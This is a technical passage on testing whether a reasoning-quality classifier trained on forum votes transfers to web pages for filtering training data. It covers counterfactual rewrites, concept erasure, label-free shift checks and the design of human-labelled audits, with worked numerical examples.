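*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduces a correction for this problem. A language model rewrites each text to change one attribute, then rewrites the result to change the attribute back. The method compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original. Both rewrites have been through the model, so the effects of any tidying should cancel out.

The table applies this to the invented example. The second rewrite restores either the forum register or the missing material. It scores 0.75 each time because the tidying adds 0.05.

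| Change in the first rewrite | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum reply becomes a news report | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Injury figures removed | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Earlier fall in injuries removed | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

The corrected results show that evidence and the opposing consideration raise the classifier's score somewhat, but by far less than the news register lowers it. These results come from one text, so a developer would average the effects over several hundred. Comparing the sizes of the effects also takes care, because changing the register alters every sentence, while removing the figures from the text may alter only one. It would also help to measure the share of texts that each change moves across the filter's cut-off.

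Reber and colleagues tested the method on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers to guide its training. They took film reviews and added typos only to those starting with a vowel. The first letter itself should not affect the score. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to change how they began, and it also corrected typos without being asked. One misspelt review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after it was rewritten not to begin with a vowel, and still scored −5.6 after a second rewrite made it begin with a vowel again. Comparing the original with only the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points.

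As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites became less accurate, while those from double rewrites stayed near zero. Comparing the average scores of reviews with and without an initial vowel also failed. Comparing forum replies that cite evidence with replies that don't has the same problem, since the two groups differ in many other ways. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

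The proof that double rewriting works depends on two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. Correcting typos probably meets the first condition, but other changes made while rewriting the register may not. A model might add a named source when turning a forum reply into news, and drop a caveat when turning news into a forum reply. The second condition fails if, for example, tidy prose raises the score of a forum reply but doesn't affect the score of a news report.

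A model given only the weakened reply can't restore the evidence that was removed, such as the fall in injuries from 41 to 33, and may invent other figures. The developer could supply the missing sentence and ask the model to work it back in. It is also worth adding evidence to some replies that originally had none, because Reber and colleagues found that adding an attribute can have a substantially different effect from removing it.

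People still have to read a sample of the rewrites. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2022) reviews research on changing a text's style and gives three conditions for success: the style changes, the content stays the same and the result reads naturally. It reports that systems which preserved meaning often changed the style very little, and that automatic measures often misjudged the results. Current language models rewrite far better than the systems in that survey, but the conditions are still a good checklist. For the register test, readers who don't know the scores should judge whether both versions give the same reasons with the same confidence.

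### Formal and informal versions of a sentence

Srinivasan and Choi (2022) ran a register test of this kind on a politeness classifier in *TyDIP*. They trained the classifier on requests between Wikipedia editors, then applied it to informal sentences from Yahoo Answers and formal rewrites of them. For example, it labelled both "why do they try to sound british ?" and the rewrite "Why do they attempt to sound British?" as impolite.

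In English, changing the formality left the label unchanged in 81% of pairs. But the formal version had the higher politeness score in 68% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if formality had no consistent effect. That share was between 70% and 73% in French, Italian and Portuguese.

The effect was hard to see without the pairs. Srinivasan and Choi also used the politeness score to pick out the formal sentences from the whole collection. Even after they adjusted the cut-off, the score was 73% accurate in English, below the 80% they would have got by calling every sentence formal. Sentences differ so much in content that comparing unrelated ones hides a modest effect of register. A developer who found no overall correlation between a classifier's score and formality could therefore wrongly conclude that register made no difference.

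The classifier may have scored the formal versions as more polite because it learned an artifact, or people may also find those versions more polite. Srinivasan and Choi had no human politeness ratings for these pairs, so it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone. If an epistemic-virtue classifier scored the formal version of a forum reply higher, researchers would likewise need human judgements of both versions to interpret the result.

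### Removing a confound

If the tests show that topic or register drives the score, the developer can try to remove its influence. Register is a confound when it is associated with the votes for reasons other than the quality of the reasoning.

Matched sampling pairs each high-voted reply in the training data with a low-voted reply to the same question, with a similar length and time of posting, and discards replies with no match. The classifier can then no longer separate the two groups by topic or length. In the example with 80 software replies and 20 political ones among the positives, matching by topic leaves 40 high-voted and 40 low-voted replies out of the original 200. The method is easy to understand, but it controls only for what the developer has measured. If every reply is from a forum, the classifier still learns nothing about news.

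In adversarial training, a second model is trained to identify the register from the classifier's internal representation of the text while the classifier learns to predict the votes. Training penalises the classifier whenever the second model succeeds. Troiano and colleagues describe research that used this approach to separate style from content. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a related method, RLACE, in which a linear model is trained to recover a concept while a restricted change to the representation is optimised to prevent this. A second model that fails to identify the register may just be too weak, so the developer should check the finished classifier with a new, more powerful model.

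Linear concept erasure removes information about a text's group from its embedding by direct calculation. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at which group a text belongs to if, and only if, every group has the same average embedding. Their method finds the smallest change to the embeddings that makes the averages equal. It rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part that correlates with the group, and reverses the rescaling.

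They tested it on short biographies by erasing the person's gender and then predicting their profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier got their profession right fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the embeddings with gender erased, the gap widened again to 0.158 and accuracy rose to 78.1%. Erasing a concept once therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier trained afterwards will be free of its influence.

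LEACE's guarantee also covers only linear models and the data used to calculate the erasure. He and colleagues applied LEACE to embeddings of face photographs and tested 85 pairs of attributes. A linear model fitted to the same data did no better than chance at detecting the erased attribute. On new photographs, nonlinear models that were given the other attribute in the pair detected the erased one with an average AUC of 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the encoder. For a web filter, the data used for erasure should include the target formats, because a correction calculated on forum posts may not work on news.

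### Penalising the right dependence

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) start from the same goal as the rewrite test. A classifier is counterfactually invariant to register if it would give a text the same score if the text had been written in another register, with everything else unchanged. Ordinary datasets don't include those alternative texts, so the researchers worked out what pattern an invariant classifier's scores would show in the available data and penalized departures from that pattern during training.

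The correct penalty depends on how the data arose. One of the paper's examples is close to forum voting. Readers see a product review and vote on whether it is helpful, so the text influences the label. A common cause might link register to votes, as when an expert community writes formally and also votes generously. In that case, the scores should have the same distribution in every register. The link might instead come from which texts the developer included. The scores should then have the same distribution across registers within the high-voted texts and within the low-voted texts, provided that register does not itself affect the votes.

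Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews, using the tone of the review as the confound. They set the threshold for a "helpful" label so that, in the training data, positive reviews were usually labeled unhelpful and negative ones were usually labeled helpful. An ordinary classifier learned this pattern and did worse than chance on test data where the pattern was strongly reversed. Classifiers trained with the matching penalty did much better on the reversed data but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. In another experiment, where the label influenced the text, the wrong penalty made the classifier more sensitive to changes in tone than no penalty did.

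A forum dataset could easily have both kinds of link. If the expert community exists and the developer also keeps only well-formatted replies with enough votes, the proof supports neither penalty. The guarantee for new domains also assumes that the share of positive texts and the way the text influences the label stay the same. It therefore doesn't cover prior shift or concept shift, both of which are likely when a forum classifier is applied to web text.

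### When register is part of the virtue

One objection applies to all of these corrections: register and careful reasoning partly overlap. Academic writers cite sources because their journals expect it, but citing sources is also part of reasoning carefully. If a developer removes everything that distinguishes academic prose from forum replies, the classifier may lose the ability to recognise citations. Counterfactual invariance has the same drawback. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that an invariant classifier ignores any part of the text that the confound influences, even where that part would help predict the label in every domain.

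Linearly erasing the difference between academic papers and forum replies can bias an unbiased classifier against papers. Suppose 70% of papers and 30% of replies are careful, and an ideal classifier gives every careful text 1 and every careless one 0. The average score is then 0.7 for papers and 0.3 for replies. Erasure makes these averages equal. If the gap between careful and careless texts stays the same size, every paper must score 0.4 lower than an equally careful reply. If replies keep their scores, a careful paper gets 0.6 and a careful reply gets 1.

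He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable for linear scores whenever the quality and the erased attribute are associated. The association was strong in their X-ray data, where 88% of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Erasing information about the tube lowered a linear model's AUC for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. A nonlinear model's AUC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Another erasure method, designed to preserve information about the diagnosis, gave retrained linear models almost the same results as LEACE.

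The researchers' alternative removes tube-related differences separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. The linear model then kept an AUC of 0.865, and the tube was about as hard to detect within each group as after ordinary erasure. For text, this would mean removing register differences separately among careful and careless texts, while allowing academic papers to be careful more often. On the face photographs, the advantage was clear only for strongly associated attributes, so the method might not be worth the trouble for a register that is only slightly more careful than others.

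This version needs labels for both register and careful reasoning, including on news and academic pages. Forum votes don't provide these labels, and a developer who has them can also check the classifier on those pages directly. Without them, it is safer to remove narrow features that the developer has already decided aren't part of careful reasoning, such as first-person pronouns or greetings, than to erase a whole register.

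The objection applies less to the tests than to the corrections, but it does affect the rewrites. A phrase like "maybe 70% sure" doesn't fit in a straight news report, so a rewriting model has to either drop the probability, which weakens the reasoning, or keep it and produce an odd report. If readers say the two versions differ in their reasoning, a change in score could be justified.

Comparing texts within a single format largely avoids this problem. Nearly all journal articles cite sources, so having citations can't explain why one article outranks another. Their ranking should depend on whether the cited work supports the claims, and a classifier that has learned only to recognise academic register will judge that no better than chance.

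## Looking for transfer failure without new labels

Labelling web pages takes time, so it makes sense to check for obvious failures first, using only the classifier, the labelled forum posts and a sample of unlabelled web pages. Some of these checks can show that the classifier has failed on a kind of page, but none can show that it works there.

### Telling forum posts from web pages

The developer can train a second model, a domain classifier, to tell forum posts from web pages. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, split the examples from each domain in half, train the domain classifier on the first halves and test it on the second halves. If it does better than chance, the domains differ.

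The domain classifier may be able to tell forum posts from web pages by length alone or by a leftover "Reply" button, so the developer should remove such leftovers and cut the texts to similar lengths. The two sources will still differ, and the classifier's success shows only that they do. Checking how many forum posts resemble the pages in each format is more useful.

Under covariate shift, the developer can estimate accuracy on news by giving more weight to forum posts that resemble news. If the domain classifier was trained on equal numbers of posts and articles, a post with a 75% probability of being news gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3, and one with a 99% probability gets 99. If 990 posts have a weight of 0.1 and ten have a weight of 99, those ten make up 91% of the total weight. The estimate then depends mostly on ten posts, and the developer should stop treating accuracy on the forum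 as evidence about news.

A large shift can also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite side. Their tests clearly detected the shift, but accuracy didn't fall. They also detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. That shift didn't harm accuracy either. These experiments used only images, but Feger and colleagues' argument detector also did well when moved from vaccination debates to Wikipedia, despite a large change in the text. A developer who rejected a forum classifier whenever a domain classifier could tell forum text from web text would reject every forum classifier, including any that worked.

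Distances between texts also don't show changes in the labels. Waldis and colleagues used a clustering measure on which training and test texts differed about as much in stance detection (86.7 out of 100) as in argument quality (78.6). But when they used the test labels to compare label proportions, they found that the proportions had barely changed in argument quality (a divergence of 0.1) and had changed greatly in stance detection (70.8).

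### Comparing scores and selected pages by format

A developer can also compare the classifier's scores on forum posts with its scores on each format. One common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores. For example, if 60% of forum posts and 85% of news articles score below 0.5, the gap at 0.5 is 0.25.

Rabanser and colleagues found that comparing a classifier's outputs was the best way overall to detect a shift. With 100 target images, it detected the simulated shifts in 47% of tests, compared with 21% for a domain classifier. With 1,000 images, the figures were 70% and 51%. A crawl provides millions of pages, so even a trivial difference will be statistically significant, and the size of the difference matters more than its significance.

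A gap may exist only because careful texts are more or less common in the new format. The classifier in the earlier example of prior shift flags 80% of careful texts and 10% of careless ones. If those rates hold on the web and it flags 13.5% of pages, then 5% of the pages are careful, because 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.135.

By the same calculation, a classifier with these error rates must flag between 10% and 80% of any large collection, whatever the share of careful texts. If it flags only 4% of news articles, the error rates must have changed, which is a clear reason to stop. A figure between 10% and 80% doesn't prove that they stayed the same.

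The implicit domain mixture gives a similar warning once the filter has selected its pages. The developer should decide in advance how far each format's share of the selected text could plausibly differ from its share of the crawl, and stop to read pages if the difference is larger. A drop as steep as the DCLM filter's for news would justify a check. The developer has most reason to stop when the filter favours formats that resemble its positive examples and nearly eliminates one that the developer needs.

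Automatic clusters are a poor substitute for format labels in these checks. Wettig and colleagues clustered pages by their embeddings and found that the clusters matched topic much more closely than format (0.46 against 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match). A developer who compared scores only between these clusters could miss a large difference between blogs and news.

A plausible mixture of formats also doesn't mean that the filter selects well, since a filter that kept the most careless tenth of every format would leave the mixture unchanged.

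### Disagreement between classifiers

Communities reward different things, so a developer can train one classifier on each community and compare the classifiers' answers on the same web pages. When two classifiers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 40% of news articles, their error rates on those news articles add up to at least 40%, so the average is at least 20%. This minimum holds for every kind of shift.

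If a filter keeps the top tenth of pages, the developer can measure how much two classifiers' selections overlap. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their selections by chance. Suppose classifiers trained on a programming forum and a politics forum share 60% of their selected forum posts but only 12% of their selected news articles. The overlap on news is barely above chance, so the developer should not use either classifier to filter news without finding out which, if either, is right.

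Agreement between classifiers is much weaker evidence, because they can make the same mistake. If every forum rewards first-person hedges, classifiers trained on different forums may all give low scores to carefully reasoned news articles that lack them.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) tested a method that estimates the error rate of two models from how often they disagree. The models had the same training data and differed only in their random settings. The estimates missed the true accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points on Amazon reviews and 17 on online comments. Training the models on different communities should reduce the number of mistakes they share, which this method can't detect, but it can't remove mistakes that come from habits common to all the communities.

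### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen label. Its average confidence on web pages is a simple estimate of its accuracy there, but this estimate is often wrong, because a neural network's confidence that matches its accuracy in one domain seldom does so in another.

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence instead. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of held-out forum posts. The developer finds the confidence level that 80% of those posts exceed, say 0.65, then calculates the share of web pages that exceed it. If 70% of news articles exceed 0.65, the estimated accuracy on news is 70%.

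This method was more accurate than the alternatives in the researchers' text experiments. Its estimates missed the true accuracy by 1.6 points on Amazon reviews and about 7 points on online comments. Average confidence missed by 2.4 and 11 points, even after a standard correction for overconfidence. The method also did well on some medical images. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that it missed by about 3 points in a test on heart images, compared with 15 for uncorrected confidence.

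The reviews and comments were each a single kind of text, so they are an easier test than moving from a forum to a newspaper. Garg and colleagues got worse results when the target images showed varieties of object absent from training. In those tests, the best version of the method was off by 7 to 18 points on average, depending on the dataset. News reports and journal articles may differ just as much from a forum classifier's training data.

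The researchers also show that, in a simplified model with one genuinely informative feature, the method overestimated accuracy when that feature had a narrower range in the target domain. This could happen with edited prose if editors remove the extremes of care and carelessness found on a forum.

When the labels are votes, the developer sets the threshold using accuracy at predicting votes. Even a perfect estimate would therefore only show how well the classifier predicts the votes a page would have received on the forum, not how well it detects careful reasoning. An estimate near 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss, is still a good reason to stop using the classifier on that format.

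### Results on text in 2025 and 2026

Ranking domains by a classifier's accuracy should be easier than estimating its accuracy in each one. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) tested such rankings on tweets from 15 American cities and reviews from 15 Amazon product categories. The classifiers, trained or prompted with labels from one city or category, detected offensive tweets or judged the sentiment of reviews. A second model then predicted which of their answers were wrong in the other cities or categories.

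The table shows the average rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. The last row uses the confidence of a language model that labels the texts itself, rather than a second model that predicts errors.

| Method | Tweets by city | Reviews by product |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | −0.09 |
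| Fine-tuned encoder | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Linear model | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Confidence of GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The best method for tweets was useless for reviews, and the linear model, one of the worst for tweets, came second for reviews. Without labels from the target domains, a developer could not have known which ranking to trust.

Part of the reason is that accuracy varied little between product categories, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 points between cities, so a small error in an estimate could change the ranking. When the researchers artificially widened the differences, the correlations rose from about 0.2 to 0.8. Accuracy may differ more between forums, news and academic prose, which would make them easier to rank, unless the change of format also makes the second model's predictions worse. Even a correct ranking wouldn't show whether the classifier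 was accurate enough on the best format.

Two studies report similar problems with language models' confidence. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) finds that models trained to predict when a language model will be right mostly learn which kinds of question are easy, and that this doesn't carry over to new questions. The average probability that the language model gave to its own words was more reliable on those questions. In *From Critic to Confidence* (2026), models learned to predict the prices of household appliances and were then tested on electronics. An ordinary fine-tuned model's confidence became much worse at predicting its errors, while confidence from a separately trained "critic" held up better.

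Agreement between repeated answers can also help, according to *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), but the method's statistical guarantee no longer applies once the data shifts. One version worked well on familiar data but did worse than raw token probabilities when transferred between sets of mathematics problems.

These results justify using the estimates to decide which formats to examine first, but a high estimated accuracy isn't enough reason to accept a classifier.

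### A bound with one unknown term

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do in a new domain. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is:

error on the web ≤ error on the forum + ½d + λ

The error on the forum is the share of posts that the classifier labels wrongly, which the developer can measure.

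The divergence, d, measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers can change from forum posts to web pages. Any two classifiers of the same type, such as two linear models with the same word features, disagree on some fraction of the posts and some fraction of the pages. The largest difference between those two fractions, over all possible pairs, is ½d. If the pair with the largest difference disagrees on 10% of posts and 30% of pages, ½d is 0.2.

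The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of forum error and web error that any single classifier of this type could achieve. If the best one is wrong on 4% of forum posts and 6% of web pages, λ is 0.1. If the trained classifier has an error of 0.15 on the forum, the bound is 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.45.

The proof compares the developer's classifier with that best joint classifier. On the web, the developer's classifier can be wrong only where the joint one is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the web is at most ½d higher than on the forum, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The web error of the developer's classifier is therefore at most its forum error plus ½d plus λ, the sum of the joint classifier's errors on the two domains.

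Estimating d requires no labels, but computing it exactly is impractical even for linear classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it using the error of a domain classifier, which here would be trained to tell forum posts from web pages. If that classifier mislabels 5% of forum posts and 5% of web pages, the estimate is 2(1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 1.8. Half of that adds 0.9 to the bound, making it almost uninformative. The true divergence may be larger, because this method gives a lower limit.

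The researchers had the same difficulty with Amazon reviews. When they trained a sentiment classifier on reviews of books or DVDs and applied it to clothing reviews, the distance term alone was well above ½, so the bound didn't guarantee better accuracy than random guessing. The bound was still useful for comparing sources, because classifiers trained on product categories further from clothing made more errors.

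The developer can't calculate λ without labels from the web, because it includes the joint classifier's error there. Ben-David and colleagues point out that someone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. They ignored λ in their experiments because words of praise mean much the same for a book and a coat, so a single classifier can judge sentiment well across products. It is riskier to assume that a single classifier can judge careful reasoning well both on a forum and across the web. Hedging, for instance, was more common among the better forecasters on a forum but less common in the more accurate notes by stock analysts.

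### Two worlds with the same pages

No check without new labels can rule out transfer failure, as a small example shows. Two hypothetical worlds have identical forums and the same 100 web pages, half of which contain hedges. Half the forum posts also contain hedges, and those are the careful ones, so the classifier learns to flag texts with hedges.

In world A, the evidence on the web pages' subjects is mixed, so the pages that hedge express the right amount of doubt and the others are overconfident. In world B, the evidence is clear. Writers hedge to avoid an inconvenient conclusion, and the pages without hedges state it correctly. Readers who look up the evidence would give every page opposite labels in the two worlds.

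| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 pages with hedges | Careful | Evasive |
| 50 pages without hedges | Overconfident | Careful |
| Pages the classifier flags | The 50 with hedges | The 50 with hedges |
| True accuracy | 100% | 0% |

Checks without new labels use only the forum posts, their labels, the web pages and the classifiers trained on the forum. These are identical in both worlds, so the domain classifier, score distributions, domain mixture, disagreement rates and confidence estimates are identical too. A check that estimates 90% accuracy is wrong by 10 points in world A and 90 points in world B. For any estimate, the two errors add up to at least 100 points, so the estimate is wrong by at least 50 points in at least one world.

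In the Ben-David bound, the two worlds differ only in λ. Suppose the available classifiers use only whether a text contains a hedge. The forum error and the divergence are then 0 in both worlds. In world A, the same rule works on the forum and the web, so λ is 0. In world B, for every forum text that a rule classifies correctly, it misclassifies a counterpart on the web. Any rule's two error rates therefore add up to 1, and λ is 1.

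Garg and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the classifier, unlabelled target data can be used to determine its accuracy only if exactly one relation between text and label in the target domain fits that data, the source data and any assumptions about the shift. Covariate shift and prior shift are both assumptions of this kind, but they can lead to different accuracy estimates.

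In a more ordinary example, the classifier flagged 13.5% of web pages. If its error rates stayed the same on the web, about 30% of those pages are careful. If flagged pages are instead as likely to be careful as flagged posts were on the forum, where half of all posts were careful, then 89% of them are. The flagged share of 13.5% is consistent with both assumptions, so we can't use it to choose between them.

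*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) finds a related limit when a model may have seen its test data during training. An evaluator who looks only at the model's outputs on that data can measure its performance accurately only if a few inputs make up most of the cases, as with common questions to a transit company's chatbot. Web articles are far more varied. Fresh unlabelled inputs help for some functions with a known mathematical structure, but careful reasoning has no such structure.

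A check could distinguish the two worlds if it used information from outside them, such as a language model's knowledge of the evidence on each subject. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) takes a similar approach. It argues that existing performance estimates become unreliable under a shift because they rely only on the model under evaluation, and it adds guidance from a second, more general model. For careful reasoning, the second model's judgements would be a new set of weak labels. These could have errors of their own, such as favouring polished prose, and the developer would need people to judge some of the same pages to find out.

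## Measuring transfer on a labelled sample of web pages

Telling world A from world B requires new labels from people who read the pages. In an audit, annotators label a sample of the pages that the classifier will score, and the developer compares their labels with the classifier's scores. The developer should report results separately for each page format, because a classifier can do well on the whole sample while failing on every format in it.

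### Choosing the pages

A simple random sample would contain too few pages of some kinds. Q&A forums supply only 0.8% of the text in the crawl that Wettig and colleagues sorted, so 1,000 random pages might include fewer than ten forum pages of this kind. If the filter keeps a tenth of all pages, it would keep only about 100 of the 1,000.

The developer can instead divide the crawl by format, divide each format into score bands, and draw a set number of pages from each band. The top band might be the tenth of pages that the filter would keep. The lower bands matter too, because they contain the careful pages that the filter rejects.

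Wettig and colleagues' 24 formats and 24 topics form 576 combinations, too many to estimate separately. Topic and format are nearly independent in their crawl, so it is usually enough for each format's sample to cover topics in their natural proportions. A few formats and topics often occur together, such as documentation and software development, and for those the audit can't easily separate the effect of format from the effect of topic.

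A model assigns the formats, so some labels will be wrong, and some pages fit more than one format. Annotators can record the format they see, but the developer should still weight each page by the stratum it was sampled from.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes testing quality classifiers on a small adversarial set as well as on ordinary web pages. For careful reasoning, the adversarial set could include pages that sound humble but give no evidence, and blunt pages that give good evidence. Because the developer picks these pages for their difficulty, the results can't be used to estimate how often a classifier makes such errors on the web, and they belong in a separate table.

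### How many pages to label

To estimate the filter's precision p (the share of accepted pages that are careful) to within a margin e at 95% confidence, the developer needs about this many labels:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Estimating a precision near 0.7 to within 0.05 at 95% confidence requires labelling 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or 323, accepted pages. A margin of 0.10 requires only 81. Repeating the estimate for each of 24 formats requires about 7,750 pages at the 0.05 margin and 1,940 at the 0.10 margin.

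At the humility study's pace, which included double labelling and discussion, the smaller audit would take about 220 hours and the larger one about 890. Long web pages would slow the work. Li and colleagues measured a median length of 451 tokens and an average of 883 in one cleaned pool of Common Crawl pages.

The smaller audit is enough for many decisions. If 81 labels give a precision of 0.7 for blogs, the true figure could be as low as 0.6 or as high as 0.8, but is very unlikely to be 0.4. If all formats were equally common, the estimate for all of them combined would have a margin of error of only 0.02.

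These numbers cover only accepted pages, but calculating AUC also requires rejected pages. With 81 labelled pages, 24 of them careful, a measured AUC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.13.

The formula also assumes the pages are independent. If the developer takes five pages from each website, and labels from the same site have a correlation of 0.2, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, from 323 to about 580. Taking one page per site avoids most of this problem.

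### Labelling the pages

Annotators need different instructions for each format. The developer can base these on the counterparts suggested earlier for news, blogs and academic prose. Annotators can score each virtue separately before deciding whether the whole page is careful, so that the source of a disagreement is easier to find.

D'Alonzo and colleagues had three annotators work through the first 50 posts together. The annotators then labelled in rounds of up to 100 posts, comparing their answers and revising the definitions between rounds. The same procedure would suit an audit's practice pages, but the developer should finalize the instructions before the audit itself begins, or early and late pages will be labelled to different standards.

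At least two annotators should label each page independently, without seeing the classifier's score, which could influence their judgement. Each annotator should label pages in several formats. If one labelled all the news and another all the blogs, a difference between the formats might only reflect a difference between the two annotators. The developer should keep the original labels even if the annotators later agree on final ones, because the final labels don't show how much the annotators disagreed.

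### Pages with several voices

A forum reply usually has one voice, but a news article quotes several people. Suppose the article about the speed limit has ten sentences, four by the reporter, three quoting the traffic researcher and three quoting the drivers' group. If annotators judge each sentence and find only the drivers' group careless, 70% of the sentences count as careful. If they judge how the reporter handled the material, they could reasonably call the whole article careful, because readers can see who gives evidence and who doesn't.

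For a filter that keeps or drops whole pages, judging how the reporter handles the quotations seems more suitable than averaging the sentences, which would penalise reporters for quoting careless people. But a language model trained on the article also learns from the quotations, so the developer may want to label the quoted reasoning separately.

D'Alonzo and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, because a single post can be both humble and arrogant. They gave each post the label with more signs and split posts that had equal numbers of both, which turned 350 posts into 359. News articles would need splitting far more often. A comment page is harder still, since it may contain comments by dozens of people who share only a subject, and the developer has to decide how to combine them into one label.

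The sample size used to calculate the margin of error is the number of pages, even if the pages are split into smaller pieces. Ten sentences from each of 81 articles, for example, count as a sample of 81.

The classifier may also process less of the page than the annotators read. An encoder with a 512-token window would reach the end of only a little over half of the pages in Li and colleagues' pool. Annotators should judge the whole page, because the filter keeps all of any page that passes. On long pages, they can also label the opening separately so that the developer can check whether errors come from text the classifier never processed.

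### When format explains the accuracy

Suppose annotators label 500 forum pages, of which 60% are careful, and 500 news pages, of which 20% are careful. A classifier that accepts every forum page and rejects every news page correctly classifies 300 careful forum pages and 400 careless news pages, so its accuracy is 70%, compared with 60% for a classifier that rejects every page.

Its AUC also looks respectable. Pairing each of the 400 careful pages with each of the 600 careless ones gives 240,000 pairs. The table divides these pairs by format and counts a tie as half a correct ranking. The last column shows another hypothetical classifier, which ranks pages perfectly within each format but scores every forum page above every news page.

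| Pages compared | Pairs | AUC of the forum detector | AUC of a good ranker that favours forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful forum and careless forum | 60,000 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Careful news and careless news | 40,000 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Careful forum and careless news | 120,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful news and careless forum | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 240,000 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The forum detector's advantage comes entirely from comparing forum pages with news pages. Within each format, it does no better than chance. The good ranker detects careful reasoning, but a filter that used it to keep the top 400 pages would take the 300 careful forum pages, then 100 careless forum pages, and no news pages.

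In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) propose reporting such comparisons separately. To test whether toxicity classifiers misjudge comments that mention particular identity groups, they calculate three AUCs for each group. The first compares positive and negative texts within the group, the second compares the group's positive texts with negative texts from elsewhere, and the third compares the group's negative texts with positive texts from elsewhere. Applied to news, a low AUC between careful news and careless pages elsewhere would indicate that the filter is likely to miss careful news.

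In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of images from one system and 1.2% of those from the other, so ranking images by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC was 0.931 on the combined images, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the two systems. It had learned something about pneumonia, but less than the combined AUC suggests.

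The researchers also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital system. When it was roughly ten times as common at one system as at the other, the network did better on new images from those two systems, but not on images from a third.

### Calibration and weighting

A classifier is well calibrated if about 70% of the pages it scores at 0.7 are careful, and the same holds for other scores. The developer should check both calibration and AUC within each format, because a calibrated classifier can still fail to rank pages. For example, if 60% of forum pages and 20% of news pages were careful, a forum detector that scored every forum page at 0.6 and every news page at 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated in both formats but unable to rank the pages within either.

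Zech and colleagues also measured calibration slopes, where 1 is ideal. The slope was 0.047 for a network trained where pneumonia was common and tested where it was rare, and 10.4 for a network trained where it was rare and tested where it was common. Small samples are only enough to detect large errors like these. Dividing 81 labels equally into three score bands leaves 27 in each, with a margin of error of nearly 0.2 per band.

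The sample deliberately overrepresents some kinds of pages, so each label should be weighted by the number of pages it represents in the crawl. Suppose a crawl has a million news pages and the filter accepts 100,000. Annotators find 40 careful pages among 100 accepted ones and 12 among 100 rejected ones. This gives an estimated 40,000 careful pages among those accepted and 108,000 among those rejected. About 15% of the news pages are therefore careful, compared with 26% of the sample, and the filter accepts 27% of the careful pages.

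Most of the uncertainty comes from the 12 careful pages among those rejected, since each represents 9,000 others. The filter could plausibly have missed anywhere from 50,000 to 165,000 careful pages. A developer who wants to know how much careful text a filter misses should therefore label more rejected pages than accepted ones.

Weighting also changes the pooled results. If the crawl had nine news pages for every forum page, the forum detector's accuracy would rise from 70% to 78% and its pooled AUC would fall from 0.71 to 0.60. Its AUC within each format would still be 0.5.

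### Disagreement between annotators

The humility study's annotators agreed only moderately about Reddit posts, and annotators also disagree about web pages. Li and colleagues had three people label 499 random web documents, and all three agreed on only 281 (56%). *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), which covers quality filters for multilingual training data, reports a majority agreement of 78.5%. For 14% of its documents, the highest and lowest ratings were more than two points apart.

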